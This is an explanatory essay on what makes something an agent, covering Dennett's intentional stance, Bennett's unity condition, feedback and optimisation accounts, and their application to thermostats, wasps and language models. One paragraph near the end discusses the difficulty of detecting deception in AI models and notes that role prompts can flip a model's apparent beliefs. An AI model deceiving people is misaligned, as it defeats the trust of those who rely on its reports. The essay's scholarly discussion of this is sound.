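# The intentional stance and the criteria for calling something an agent

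## What is being asked when we ask whether something is an agent

An agent is a system that acts for goals of its own. People are agents if anything is, and a stone is not. There is no agreement about the cases in between, such as animals, control devices and computer programs, partly because the word means different things in different fields. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) cites separate literatures on agency in biology, philosophy, psychology, law and computer science. As a starting point, it proposes three dimensions of agency: rigid preferences, independent operation, and persistence with a goal despite obstacles.

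Five examples bring out most of what people disagree about.

A thermostat turns a boiler on when a room gets too cold and off when it is warm enough. If someone opens a window, the boiler runs longer to keep the room at the set temperature, which is much of what people mean by pursuing a goal. But a person chose that temperature, and a repairman can explain everything the device does without mentioning goals. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) placed the thermostat at the bottom of a continuous scale that extends up to human beings. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, was more reluctant, and thought that simple thermostats could be studied without attributing beliefs to them, as Thellman and Ziemke (2019) report in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*.

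Dennett makes a serious point with a joke about a lectern. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would not move, and the lectern does not move. Nobody concludes that lecterns are agents, but people disagree about why they aren't. Dennett's reason was that attributing the belief and desire told us nothing we did not already know. Someone else might say that the lectern does nothing, or that it has no inner states that could be beliefs. The choice of reason matters for a thermostat, which does do something, even though an engineer learns nothing new by crediting it with desires.

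A digger wasp stocks a burrow with paralysed insects for her young to eat. In the usual account, which goes back to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, she leaves her prey at the entrance, inspects the burrow, then comes out and drags the prey inside. If someone moves the prey a few inches while she is below, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. She may do this many times, though Fabre also found wasps that dropped the extra inspection after a few rounds. She normally looks like a mother providing for her offspring, but when someone moves the prey, she looks more like she is repeating a fixed routine. People disagree about how much this repetition should count in deciding whether she is an agent.

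A chess program plays as if it wanted to win. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) argued that an opponent does best to treat it as if it did, though he also called its rationality "pinched and artificial" because the machine only plays chess. Few people deny that it is useful to describe the program as wanting to win, but people disagree about whether the description is true.

The last case is a language model that carries out tasks. A language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to produce text of its own. To make one act, engineers add a harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that a harness is ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly, connects it to outside tools and feeds the results back to it. The paper defines agents as things that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt how they act. Taken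 strictly, that definition excludes the thermostat, which responds to the temperature but never changes its rule for responding.

Whether such a system has goals of its own is another matter. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a language agent whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Its designers also had agents of this kind consider their goals before deciding whether to attend to something new. Did this one want there to be a party, or was it continuing a text about someone who wants one? Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions for having internal representations, and treat dispositions to act as a separate issue. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, hold that the models cannot plausibly have the right kinds of intentions, so their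 outputs have no literal meaning. On a deflationary view, a model only passes on what people wrote, as a photocopier or a printing press does. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend that view even for sentences nobody had written before, but raise a different difficulty for it, from cases where a model seems to refer to something new.

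### Goals, beliefs and the numbers that stand for them

A goal is an outcome that a system acts to bring about, such as a warm room or checkmate. A system is goal-directed when its actions are organized around bringing about some outcome, and the criteria of agency are largely attempts to specify what this organization requires. An attribution is an observer's claim that a system has a certain goal or belief, and it may be wrong.

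Dennett describes a mouse that sees a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. We can easily predict that the mouse will go to the cheese. The prediction draws on a belief, a state that represents how things are (the cat is on the left), and a desire, a state that favours some outcome (eating the cheese). A belief has to be more than stored information. Someone who owns an English encyclopaedia but can't read English has the information in one sense, but cannot act on it.

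Beliefs and desires are about something, and philosophers call this aboutness intentionality. The word can mislead because, as Thellman and Ziemke point out, intending to do something is only one case of it. The mouse's fear of the cat has intentionality just as much as any plan to avoid it. A thermostat's states are about something only in a very weak sense. Dennett observed that the same mechanism, attached to other inputs and outputs, would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so it is hard to say that anything in the device by itself is about heat.

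A policy is the rule, possibly probabilistic, by which a system picks an action in each situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model navigating grids and writes a policy as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. The situations are squares and the actions are up, down, left and right. A policy might be to go up from a certain square nine times in ten and left one time in ten. A policy describes what a system does or would do, without mentioning goals.

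A utility function represents goals by assigning each outcome a number for how much it is wanted, for instance 1 for winning a chess game, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. Probabilities can represent beliefs. Together, the utility function and the probabilities give a policy of choosing the action with the highest average utility, where each outcome is weighted by its probability.

Working backwards from the policy to beliefs and desires is harder, because different combinations can produce the same behaviour. Suppose that the mouse can stay at home, for a utility of 0, or make a dash that ends either in cheese, worth 1, or in the cat, worth −100. If it puts the chance of the cat at p, the dash is worth (1 − p) − 100p = 1 − 101p, so the mouse should go only if p is below about one in a hundred. If we see it stay at home, perhaps it thinks the cat unlikely (p = 0.02) and dreads it. But a mouse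 that minded the cat much less (−4) and thought it fairly likely (p = 0.3) would also stay, since its dash would be worth 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5. As Dennett pointed out, attributions of belief and desire depend on each other, and the observer has to anchor them in something else, such as what the animal needs to survive.

### Three stances towards a chess program

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, one uses the computer's physical make-up and the laws of nature to trace the energy through its circuits until a move comes out. This is hopeless in practice, except for predictions such as that an unplugged machine will do nothing. From the design stance, one predicts from what the system is built (or, for an organism, evolved) to do, here by working through the program's instructions and assuming that nothing breaks. From the intentional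 stance, one treats the computer as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, works out the best move given the position and the aim of checkmate, and expects that move.

### Usefulness, agency and experience

Treating something as an agent can be useful even when it isn't one. In an example from Thellman and Ziemke, people watching a cartoon duck chase two chipmunks explain the chase by what the duck wants, though they know it doesn't want anything. Thellman and Ziemke criticise research on robots for conflating four questions: whether attributing mental states to a robot helps people predict its behaviour, whether robots have minds, whether people think they do, and which mental states people attribute to them. Many studies show that people take the intentional stance towards robots, but as of 2019 very few had measured whether this improved people's predictions of the robots' behaviour.

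The question of whether robots "have minds" needs dividing again, into whether they act for goals and whether they have experiences, such as pain or the look of red. Ordinary people seem to make a similar division. Thellman and Ziemke cite a 2007 study by Gray, Gray and Wegner in which respondents tended to credit robots with memory, planning and thought but not with fear, pain or pleasure, though later studies found the boundary in other places. A chess program might have goals and feel nothing. The criteria in the following sections concern only usefulness and agency, so evidence about experience would have to come from elsewhere.

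Philosophers disagree about how whether we can usefully treat something as an agent relates to whether it is one. In 1971 Dennett kept the two questions separate. He called the chess computer an intentional system, meaning that we can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, without claiming that it really had any. By 1981 he held that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense of the word. If he is right, once we know how well the strategy works for something, there is nothing further to find out about whether it is an agent; otherwise, we need another criterion.

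### Watching, intervening and looking inside

Criteria for agency differ in the evidence needed to apply them. Some can be applied just by watching behavior, such as a wasp stocking her burrow. Others require an experiment that changes the situation, as when Fabre moved the wasp's prey. Still others depend on what happens inside the animal or machine while it acts.

Arghal and colleagues, who say there is no established way to reliably attribute goals to such systems, tried all of these on one language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model received a grid of walls and open squares as text and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. They first observed its behavior, comparing its moves with the best possible ones. Its accuracy fell steadily as the grids grew larger and the walls denser. This decline is hard to interpret because a system that misses a goal may be pursuing it but lack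 the ability to reach it. Good performance is also hard to interpret, since a system with some other goal may behave well for as long as that serves its purpose.

The experimenters then mirrored, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes don't affect the difficulty, and they found no significant change in performance, which is evidence against a habit tied to particular layouts. They also added a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the non-optimal moves went towards it. This could be read as a lapse in pursuing the goal, or as a sign of some other influence on the system that the experimenters never asked for, and the counts are consistent with both readings.

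Finally they looked inside the model with probes, small programs that learn to read information off a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a coarse map showing the positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves broadly fitted the map. This is suggestive, but a map does not count as a belief just because someone can read it off a system. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists four conditions for an internal state to count as a belief: it must be true where we would expect the system to be right, fit with the system's other such states, turn up across different domains, and typically help to produce what the system does. The last condition is partly about behaviour, so even this kind of criterion cannot rest on internal states alone.

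### The calibration problem

Any of these criteria needs to be checked against cases where we already know the answer. A maker of thermometers can test a new one in melting ice because she knows on other grounds how cold melting ice is. But the only agent whose goals each of us seems to know directly is oneself. Other people come close, since they resemble us and can tell us what they want, so the obvious check is whether a criterion gives the right answer for human beings. If it does, that may be because it picks out the pursuit of goals or because it picks out likeness to us, and we cannot tell which by looking only at people. The calibration problem is that a wasp or a language model might have one of these without the other, and we have no independent answer to check the criterion against in those cases.

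Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, thinks that when we ordinarily say what someone believes, we measure that person "against ourselves". He says this is why we are at a loss to say what the very strange or the insane believe. Dennett granted that treating the inhabitants of a distant planet as agents is a sort of anthropomorphism, but he called it "conceptually innocent" because we carry over only the categories of rationality, perception and action, and none of our peculiarly human hopes or tastes. This is a good reply about tastes, but our idea of what counts as rational may still depend partly on the kind of creature we are.

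An observer may wrongly read a goal into behavior that merely resembles ours, or miss a goal because the system pursues it in a way no person would. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) makes a related criticism of how researchers judge ability. Psychologists accept that one student may pass an exam by cheating and another may fail from nerves despite knowing the material. Researchers who test language models readily doubt a success, but they almost never consider that a failure might hide a real ability.

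A finding can be real even if it is measured by a human standard. The foot is named after a part of the human body, but a table three feet long has that length whoever measures it. A claim is observer-relative if it is true only given some observer's choices, such as interests, concepts or units of description. The choice of feet over metres is observer-relative, but the table's length is not. With agency, it is much harder to tell which parts depend on the observer, and the answer may differ from one criterion to the next.

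Executive function is the mental control, such as inhibition, working memory and switching, that keeps behaviour on a goal, which is close to what most criteria of agency require. Tests of executive function are clearly modelled on humans, because psychologists designed them on and for people who had been to school and decided in advance which responses would count as success. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) describes psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities by standard tests, as the most mature discipline for evaluating intelligence and also the most anthropocentric. Researchers now give executive-function tests to animals and AI systems as well. A poor score could mean that the animal or system fails to keep to its goals, or only that it does not take tests the way schooled people do.

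## Dennett's intentional stance and the objections to it

Some critics of Dennett's 1981 view think it counts too many things as believers, such as thermostats. Others think it makes a thing's beliefs depend on who is predicting its behavior.

### The strategy step by step

In *True Believers*, Dennett describes an observer who first decides to treat a system as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose. Without looking inside the system for beliefs, she then predicts that it will do what an agent with those beliefs and desires ought to do.

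Someone taking the intentional stance works out a system's beliefs by crediting it with every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. Someone who watched a gun being loaded knows that it is loaded, and we would need an extraordinary story to accept that he didn't. Anyone at a party could count the people in glasses and the people in trousers, but nobody knows the ratio because nobody cares. This rule credits people with a little too much, since they forget things, and it leaves out their mistakes. Dennett thinks that a false belief always needs a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the next barstool is right that he is in a bar, that the stool is a yard away and that he seems to see a snake.

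The observer starts by attributing to the system desires for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then adds desires for whatever it believes is a means to these. She starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, and lowers her estimate when she has to.

Dennett's own example of a prediction can be worked through in full. A telephone rings in Mrs Gardner's kitchen and an observer hears her side of the call. Someone she calls "dear" is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner. She asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine and to drive carefully. The observer can now reason as follows:

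1. The caller believes that Mrs Gardner expects two people and a bottle of wine, because she has just said so. He also knows where he lives, where his car is and that shops sell wine.
2. He wants the boss to come to dinner, and presumably wants the dinner to go well and to get home unhurt.
3. Given all this, he ought to collect the boss, stop at a shop, buy wine, get back into the car and drive home.
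4. So within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle.

The observer doesn't know which shop he will use or what he will do if the first one is shut, but she doesn't need to, because a rational agent who finds one shop shut tries another. She also can't say which wine he will buy. The strategy often narrows the options without picking one, as in chess, where perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves are worth considering. She is also clearly using more than the assumption that he is rational. She knows how people treat their bosses, which gives some support to Stich's charge that we attribute beliefs by comparing others with ourselves.

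In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett observed that when a prediction made from the intentional stance fails, we first revise what we think the person knew or wanted, and only later doubt that he is rational. If we expect someone to arrive by car and no car comes, for example, we might suppose that he misheard what he was told. This is often the right response, but an observer who can always revise the beliefs afterwards can make the strategy fit any behaviour.

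### The lectern and the clever engineer

If a believer is whatever the intentional strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously", then to believe that it is raining, for example, is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. Dennett compares the strategy with astrology. If birth dates predicted what some people would do, we could call those people astrological systems, but as far as we know there aren't any. Intentional systems do exist, and they include some unexpected things. A clam that has sensed danger keeps its shell closed until it is "convinced" that the danger has passed. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second best, and used this idea to work out how to protect a water pump.

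The example of the lectern that wants to stay where it is shows why correct predictions can't be enough. We already knew that the lectern would stay put and chose a belief and a desire to match, so attributing them told us nothing new. The observer in Mrs Gardner's kitchen based her attributions on the caller's situation, and her prediction that the car would come could have been wrong. Dennett therefore requires the intentional stance to give us predictions that we could not already make by simpler means.

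Whether the intentional stance adds anything to what we already know depends on who is predicting. A householder may find it useful to think of a thermostat as wanting the room warm, while a heating engineer, who understands the device completely, gains nothing from doing so. Dennett denies that this makes the thermostat a believer for one of them and not for the other. He says we are free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it would work if we did is an objective fact.

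### The Martian and the stockbroker

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the same worry about human beings. Suppose Martians were so good at physics that they could predict everything we do by tracking particles. They could predict the Dow Jones index days ahead without supposing that anyone on Wall Street wants anything, just as engineers can predict what a thermostat will do without supposing that it wants anything. If having beliefs depends on whether the predictor needs the intentional stance, then we have no beliefs as far as the Martians are concerned.

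Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern in the world. In his example, a stockbroker telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors, and the Martians predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have dialled with the other hand, or a colleague could have placed the order in different words, and the effect on the market would have been the same. A Martian who doesn't see that these are all ways of ordering 500 shares has missed what they have in common.

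Dennett also imagines a Martian and a human competing to predict what follows Mrs Gardner's telephone call. Both predict correctly. The Martian has to calculate, among much else, that a car will slow down at an intersection five miles from the house and so avoid hitting another car. The human knows nothing about the intersection. If the Martian had no notion of beliefs and desires, the human's success would look like magic to him.

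This is a good argument that there is a pattern, but it is less clear that the Martian is ignorant of anything. If he can calculate what will happen, he can presumably also calculate what would have happened if the broker had used his other hand. He would then know every fact that Dennett mentions, though as separate entries in an enormous list. Dennett has to say that the way the entries group together is a further fact about the world. Dennett does point out that the Martian must have the concepts needed to see this grouping, since anyone who observes, predicts and makes bets already regards himself as having beliefs and aims. That shows that the Martian could find the pattern if he looked, but it leaves open what he gets wrong if he never does.

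### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tried to say what makes a pattern real, using the idea of compression from information theory. The most direct way to record a picture made of black and white dots is a bit map, which lists the colour of every dot, using one bit (one yes-or-no answer) for each. The picture contains a real pattern if some description of the picture is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has found that description.

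His example is a picture of 900 dots that form a row of evenly spaced black squares, with some dots switched at random. Suppose that 1% are wrong. We can describe the picture by giving the rule for the squares and then listing the nine exceptions. It takes about 10 bits to say where each exception is, so the whole list needs about 90 bits, plus a few for the rule, instead of 900. With more noise the saving shrinks. If each dot has a chance q of being wrong, the best possible code needs on average

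H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

bits per dot. For the whole picture this comes to about 420 bits when q is 10%, about 730 when it is 25%, and the full 900 when it is 50%. At 50% the squares have disappeared, and no description that starts from them saves anything. The website Geometry Matters illustrates the same thing with six increasingly noisy checkerboards. Each takes up 65 KB uncompressed, and they compress to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB.

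In the stockbroker's case, the bit map would be a list of where all the particles go. "He wants to buy 500 shares and believes that this number reaches the exchange" is much shorter, but it leaves out nearly everything, including which fingers he used, and it will sometimes be wrong. Dennett accepts this. The squares are there in the picture with 10% noise, although anyone who relies on them will get about one dot in ten wrong. Someone who needs greater accuracy can use a longer description.

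Dennett's second example is the Game of Life, a grid whose underlying physics is fully known because its cells switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. Small groups of cells called gliders travel diagonally across the grid, and someone who knows about them can often predict what will happen without checking every cell. On a large enough grid, one could build a computer out of such shapes and have it play chess. The rule would still determine every cell at every step, but the quickest way to predict the computer's next move would be to look for a good chess move, which would take far less work than applying the rule to every cell.

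Compression is a better reply to the Martian objection than to the lectern objection. A lectern's history is extremely easy to compress, since "it stayed there" covers years of it. There is therefore a real pattern, but the short description doesn't mention beliefs. To show that something is a believer, we would need to show that a description in terms of beliefs and desires does better than the available descriptions that leave them out. Formal tests of agency try to make this comparison.

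### Realism or instrumentalism?

A realist about beliefs thinks that people have them whether or not anyone finds it useful to say so. An instrumentalist thinks that talk of beliefs is a tool for prediction, and that it is a mistake to ask what it corresponds to in the world. Critics have called Dennett an instrumentalist, and he sounded like one in 1971, when he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict it. In *True Believers* he claims to be both a realist and an interpretationist. He says that belief is an objective phenomenon, but that one can discern it only by using the intentional strategy and confirm it only by seeing how well the strategy works.

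In *Real Patterns*, Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. We can't find a centre of gravity by cutting an object open, but we can use its position to predict whether a loaded lorry will tip over. He contrasts it with the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless. Dennett thinks beliefs are real in the way that centres of gravity are, and he declines to say whether this makes him a realist.

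Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests separating the question of whether statements such as "she believes that the shop is shut" are true from the question of whether there are such items as beliefs. One might answer yes to the first and no to the second. That seems a fair description of Dennett's position, and it makes the position sound somewhat less paradoxical.

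Dennett still disagrees with stricter realists about cases where people are muddled. A man might insist that his business is sound while quietly moving his savings out of it. A strict realist thinks there must be a fact about what the man believes, however hard it is to discover. Dennett thinks that if two interpretations predict the man about equally well, and better than any others, there is nothing further to discover. He adds that it is an objective fact about the man that no single interpretation fits.

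Much of this depends on whether a belief has to be a distinct state in the head that causes behaviour. Dennett expected some version of the theory that brains store beliefs in a language-like code to prove correct, because he could not see how else a finite brain could cope with so many different situations. But he considered this a guess about how brains work, not part of what it means to believe something. Anyone who thinks it is part of the meaning will want to look inside the system, and will point to cases like Ned Block's imaginary machine, which converses sensibly by looking up every reply in a table.

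### Thermostats and Bennett's unity condition

Dennett admits that his view makes it easy to count as having beliefs, and he uses the thermostat to explain why this doesn't much bother him. He half-jokingly grants it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. These are hardly about rooms or boilers, since the same device could control a water tank. He then imagines giving it an eye to spot shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is likely to be cold. It also learns to shop around for fuel and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device harder to move to another job without rebuilding it, and makes it more natural to say that its states are about the temperature of this room. Dennett says there is no single point, in the series from an ordinary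 thermostat to human beings, at which representation of the world begins.

Many readers agree that there is a series but think the ordinary thermostat should not be in it. Bennett, who agreed with Dennett on most questions, offered a way to exclude it. He first asks why we should ever explain behaviour by beliefs and desires when a chemical explanation would be deeper and more precise. He finds two answers in Dennett. One is that we often don't know the chemistry, and the other is that we may describe things however we like. Bennett thinks the second answer is what makes people angry about thermostats. His own answer is that explanations by goals can group together pieces of behaviour that have nothing else in common. His unity condition is that talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only when it does this.

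He illustrates the condition with two animals. One lives in water and gets food by waving its tentacles and bringing them towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. A single link from one kind of stimulus to one kind of movement covers everything it does, so we have no reason to say that it wants food. The other animal runs, swims, climbs or kills in response to various smells and sounds. No single stimulus or movement is common to all these occasions, but each time there was something the animal could do to get food, and it did something of that sort. We can't describe this pattern without mentioning food, so we are entitled to say that the animal is after food.

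This would be too strict if the animal had to be right every time, so Bennett allows for error. The situation only has to resemble, as far as the animal can tell, situations in which it could get food, and the movement only has to be one that would probably have worked in those situations. Suppose an animal snaps up flies and occasionally a piece of bark that the wind blows past. If it also catches flies in other ways, and ignores every other chance to eat bark, then it probably mistook the bark for a fly rather than wanting the bark itself. The evidence comes from the rest of the animal's behaviour, and Bennett thinks Dennett was wrong to say that we have to consult its evolutionary history.

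An ordinary thermostat fails the condition. It keeps the room warm whether someone has opened a window or the night has turned cold, but both reach it as a low temperature at the sensor, and it always responds by closing a switch. If someone holds ice against the sensor in a hot room, the boiler comes on. The rule "it closes the switch when the sensor is cold" covers this case too, so we don't need to say that the thermostat falsely believes the room is cold. The digger wasp also does poorly on the condition when someone keeps moving her prey, at least in the version where she never stops inspecting the burrow, although this is only one part of what she does.

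Dennett's improved thermostat does much better, because seeing people shiver, hearing a complaint and buying fuel have little in common except their connection with keeping the room warm. So Bennett and Dennett would probably agree about which machines are interesting, but they disagree about the bottom of the scale. Bennett also treats intentionality as a matter of degree, but he thinks that a thing can have none at all. He advises Dennett to drop the word "stance" because it suggests, contrary to Dennett's own view, that we may attribute beliefs to anything we please.

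The condition's weak point is that someone has to decide what counts as one kind of stimulus or movement. Two smells that seem different to us may act on the same receptor in the animal, and running and swimming may come from the same pattern of signals to the muscles. Biology can correct some of these judgements, so they are not simply up to the observer, but Bennett gives no general rule for making them.

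Bennett also explains why an animal's separate mechanisms for getting food might belong together. If a dozen mechanisms all just happen to bring an animal food, that alone gives us no reason to expect it to dig for food when we have never seen it dig. But evolution may have kept the mechanisms because they got food for the animal's ancestors, or the animal may have learned from experience which actions bring it food. Bennett mentions in passing that one form of special creation would also provide a reason, which suggests that a designer's aims could play the same part for a machine.

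### Interpretationism about language models

Language models are the first machines for which Dennett's criterion gives a positive answer that many people take seriously. *AI Wellbeing* points out that interpretationism judges a system by how it is disposed to behave, so it doesn't rule out believers just because they are artificial. In Lederman and Mahowald's example of what the approach can explain, a model uses an invented name, "Marion Starlight", in place of "Robespierre". The simplest explanation is that the model intends the two names to be equivalent, which also predicts how it would answer further questions about Marion Starlight. Those questions and answers could vary endlessly and have little in common except that the answers fit Robespierre, so the attribution seems to pass Bennett's test as well. Lederman and Mahowald don't claim to have shown that interpretationism is true,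 and they call its picture of belief stark and perhaps counterintuitive.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) also makes a limited case for attributing fairly undemanding states, such as beliefs and desires, to language models, but urges more care about consciousness. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, urges caution about belief too. He thinks the word belongs in explanations of creatures that find things out by interacting with the world, and a simple chatbot can't check whether a pot is full of water. He grants that less caution is needed as engineers give models sight and other ways of interacting with the world. Dennett made a similar point about adding eyes and ears to a thermostat.

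The philosopher David Chalmers keeps much of Dennett's method but not his conclusion. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) says that programmes like Dennett's, which interpret a system from its behaviour alone, have gradually lost ground to ones that also use facts about its workings. He thinks we need to know an AI system's goals and its picture of the world, because a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". But he says that goals in this sense don't require a mind, and that even a thermostat plausibly has a goal. Much as Dennett said about the Martian, Chalmers concedes that an explanation in terms of algorithms will often predict a system better than one in terms of goals, but says it may not give us the system's reasons, or generalisations that people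 can follow.

Chalmers introduces the term "quasi-belief" in a later paper, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. By his definition, which Congdon (2025) quotes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, a system has a quasi-belief that something is so if an appropriate scheme can interpret its behaviour as believing it. Quasi-desires work the same way. This is the interpretationist's definition of belief, but Chalmers stipulates it as the meaning of a new word. He says that most philosophers don't think being interpretable in this way is enough for belief. He therefore drops Dennett's 1981 thesis and returns to something like the more cautious position of 1971. He adds terms that let people discuss whether a model takes itself to be writing code for Linux or for Windows without first settling whether it can believe anything.

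Chalmers acknowledges that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, and says that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them. Congdon objects that ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, could then count as quasi-desiring to know more about the person typing, and that the difference between ELIZA and a modern model doesn't feel like one of degree. Bennett's condition would help exclude ELIZA, which matched words in the user's input and returned stock phrases. A short list of rules covers that behaviour, so the supposed desire explains nothing extra. Congdon also thinks that we will eventually have to find out whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs, a distinction that Dennett's thesis does not allow.

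The more serious difficulty is that a model's apparent beliefs are easy to change. Congdon notes that telling a model to act as a villain immediately inverts its quasi-beliefs, and he doubts that anything so fragile is a psychological state. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the same problem because catching a model lying requires knowing what it believes, since a system without beliefs can't deceive anyone. But models readily treat a description of a situation as a cue to play a role, which can make it much harder to attribute beliefs to them than to people or animals. Chalmers answers that people are unreliable too. We can credit a model with a belief, true or false, when it keeps giving the same answer, but if the answer changes with the prompt, the model may have no stable belief, or only one relative to the context.

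Dennett would presumably tell us to look for the interpretation that predicts best, and the villain's case has several. We might say that the model wants to do as the user asks and believes that the user wants a villain. This has the advantage of predicting that it will drop the part when the user tells it to. Congdon prefers to think of the model as a simulator, which produces whatever text is most plausible in the circumstances and has no settled views of its own. That covers the villain and the helpful assistant equally well. But we can't use this view to predict what the villain will say next without asking what such a character would believe and want, so we end up taking the intentional stance toward the character instead of the model. Chalmers attributes the quasi-beliefs to the thread of computation that carries a single conversation, rather than to the model or the character. Dennett's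 criterion can be applied to all three, and may give a different answer for each.

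## Reliable pursuit of an end as the mark of a goal

Dennett's criterion concerns how well an observer can predict a system by attributing beliefs and desires to it. An older criterion, which doesn't refer to beliefs, is that a system has a goal if it reaches the same end from many starting points and gets back on course when something disturbs it. A thermostat meets this criterion, but so does a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl.

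### Negative feedback

The modern version goes back to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). During the war, Wiener and Bigelow had tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between how things are and some other state.

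Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to study animals and machines in the same way, by comparing inputs with outputs and ignoring internal structure. They called behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, such as contact with a target. They admitted that "can interpret" is vague, and relied on examples. A clock runs in an orderly way, but its movement isn't directed towards any final state. A gun may serve someone's purpose, but it works just as well when fired at random. A target-seeking torpedo counts as purposeful because it steers by the target.

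The torpedo uses negative feedback, so its remaining error controls what it does next. In a thermostat, the error is the gap between the actual temperature and the one on the dial. Suppose a machine corrects a fixed fraction k of its error e at each step, so that the next error is (1 − k)e. If k is 0.5, an error of 8 shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. If k is 2.5, the machine overcorrects, and the error goes from 8 to −12, then 18, then −27. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared a machine that overshoots like this with a patient with a damaged cerebellum. When he tries to drink, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears his mouth, and the water spills.

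Some purposeful acts happen too fast to be corrected. A snake's strike at a frog is over before any signal from the frog could change it. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, but also suggested that all purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some time. Both claims can be true, because the snake sees the frog before it strikes. But someone who watched only the strike would see no correction. So although correction is good evidence of a goal, a short stretch of behaviour without it is only weak evidence that there is no goal.

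The 1943 paper traces the idea of purpose to our own voluntary actions, in which we choose to drink from the glass but do not choose which muscles to contract. The concept therefore comes from the observer's psychology, but the torpedo's corrections do not, and anyone could record them without knowing what it is like to choose something.

### Persistence and plasticity

Philosophers of biology kept reliable pursuit of an end as the mark of a goal but no longer required an error signal. Following Ernest Nagel, McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, describes goal-directed systems by their persistence, which is returning to a path after an error or a disturbance, and their plasticity, which is finding the same path from different starting points. A cell that moves along a chemical gradient in an embryo has both, since the gradient guides it from wherever it starts and guides it back if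 something knocks it aside.

McShea explains both features by the larger structure in which a thing moves, such as the gradient around the cell. He and others call this explanation field theory. It covers animals looking for food, thermostats, torpedoes, developing embryos and human beings pursuing their aims. McShea (2023) adds that most evolutionary trends would count as goal-directed to some degree. Because the guidance comes from outside, the thing guided doesn't need to represent where it is going. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) states that goal-directedness in this sense "requires no intentionality".

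This is a very broad notion of a goal. *Living systems are targeted* (2025) objects that field theory models organisms on artefacts and treats them as by-products of the fields that guide them. The objection has some force, because we usually think that an animal looking for food contributes more to its own behaviour than a cell drifting up a gradient does, and the criteria of persistence and plasticity don't capture that difference.

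### The thermostat and the ball

Alex Flint gives a more exact definition in *The ground of optimization*. An optimising system tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of states, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite disturbances along the way. The system includes everything involved, so for a team building a house, it includes the builders, the bricks and the site. If someone removes a wall overnight, the builders put it back the next day.

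Flint gives the example of a short program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving a guess. Someone can overwrite the guess while the program is running, and it will still arrive at 1.41421. Flint counts every number the computer can store as a possible starting point, but this is too broad. If someone changes the guess to −1, the program will settle on −1.41421, the negative square root of 2. Testing only the expected kinds of disturbance can therefore lead one to overestimate a basin.

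The definition excludes many systems. If someone nudges a billiard ball while several are in motion, the balls come to rest somewhere else. A satellite that gets a push stays in its new orbit. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't return a drop that is already outside.

To apply the definition to a thermostat, we treat the room, boiler and thermostat as one system. The target states are those in which the room is at about 20 degrees. The basin contains the states in which the equipment works, there is fuel, and the weather is cool enough for the room to need heating but not so cold that the boiler can't heat it to the target. The system can absorb a perturbation such as an open window, but a cut wire or a heatwave takes it out of the basin.

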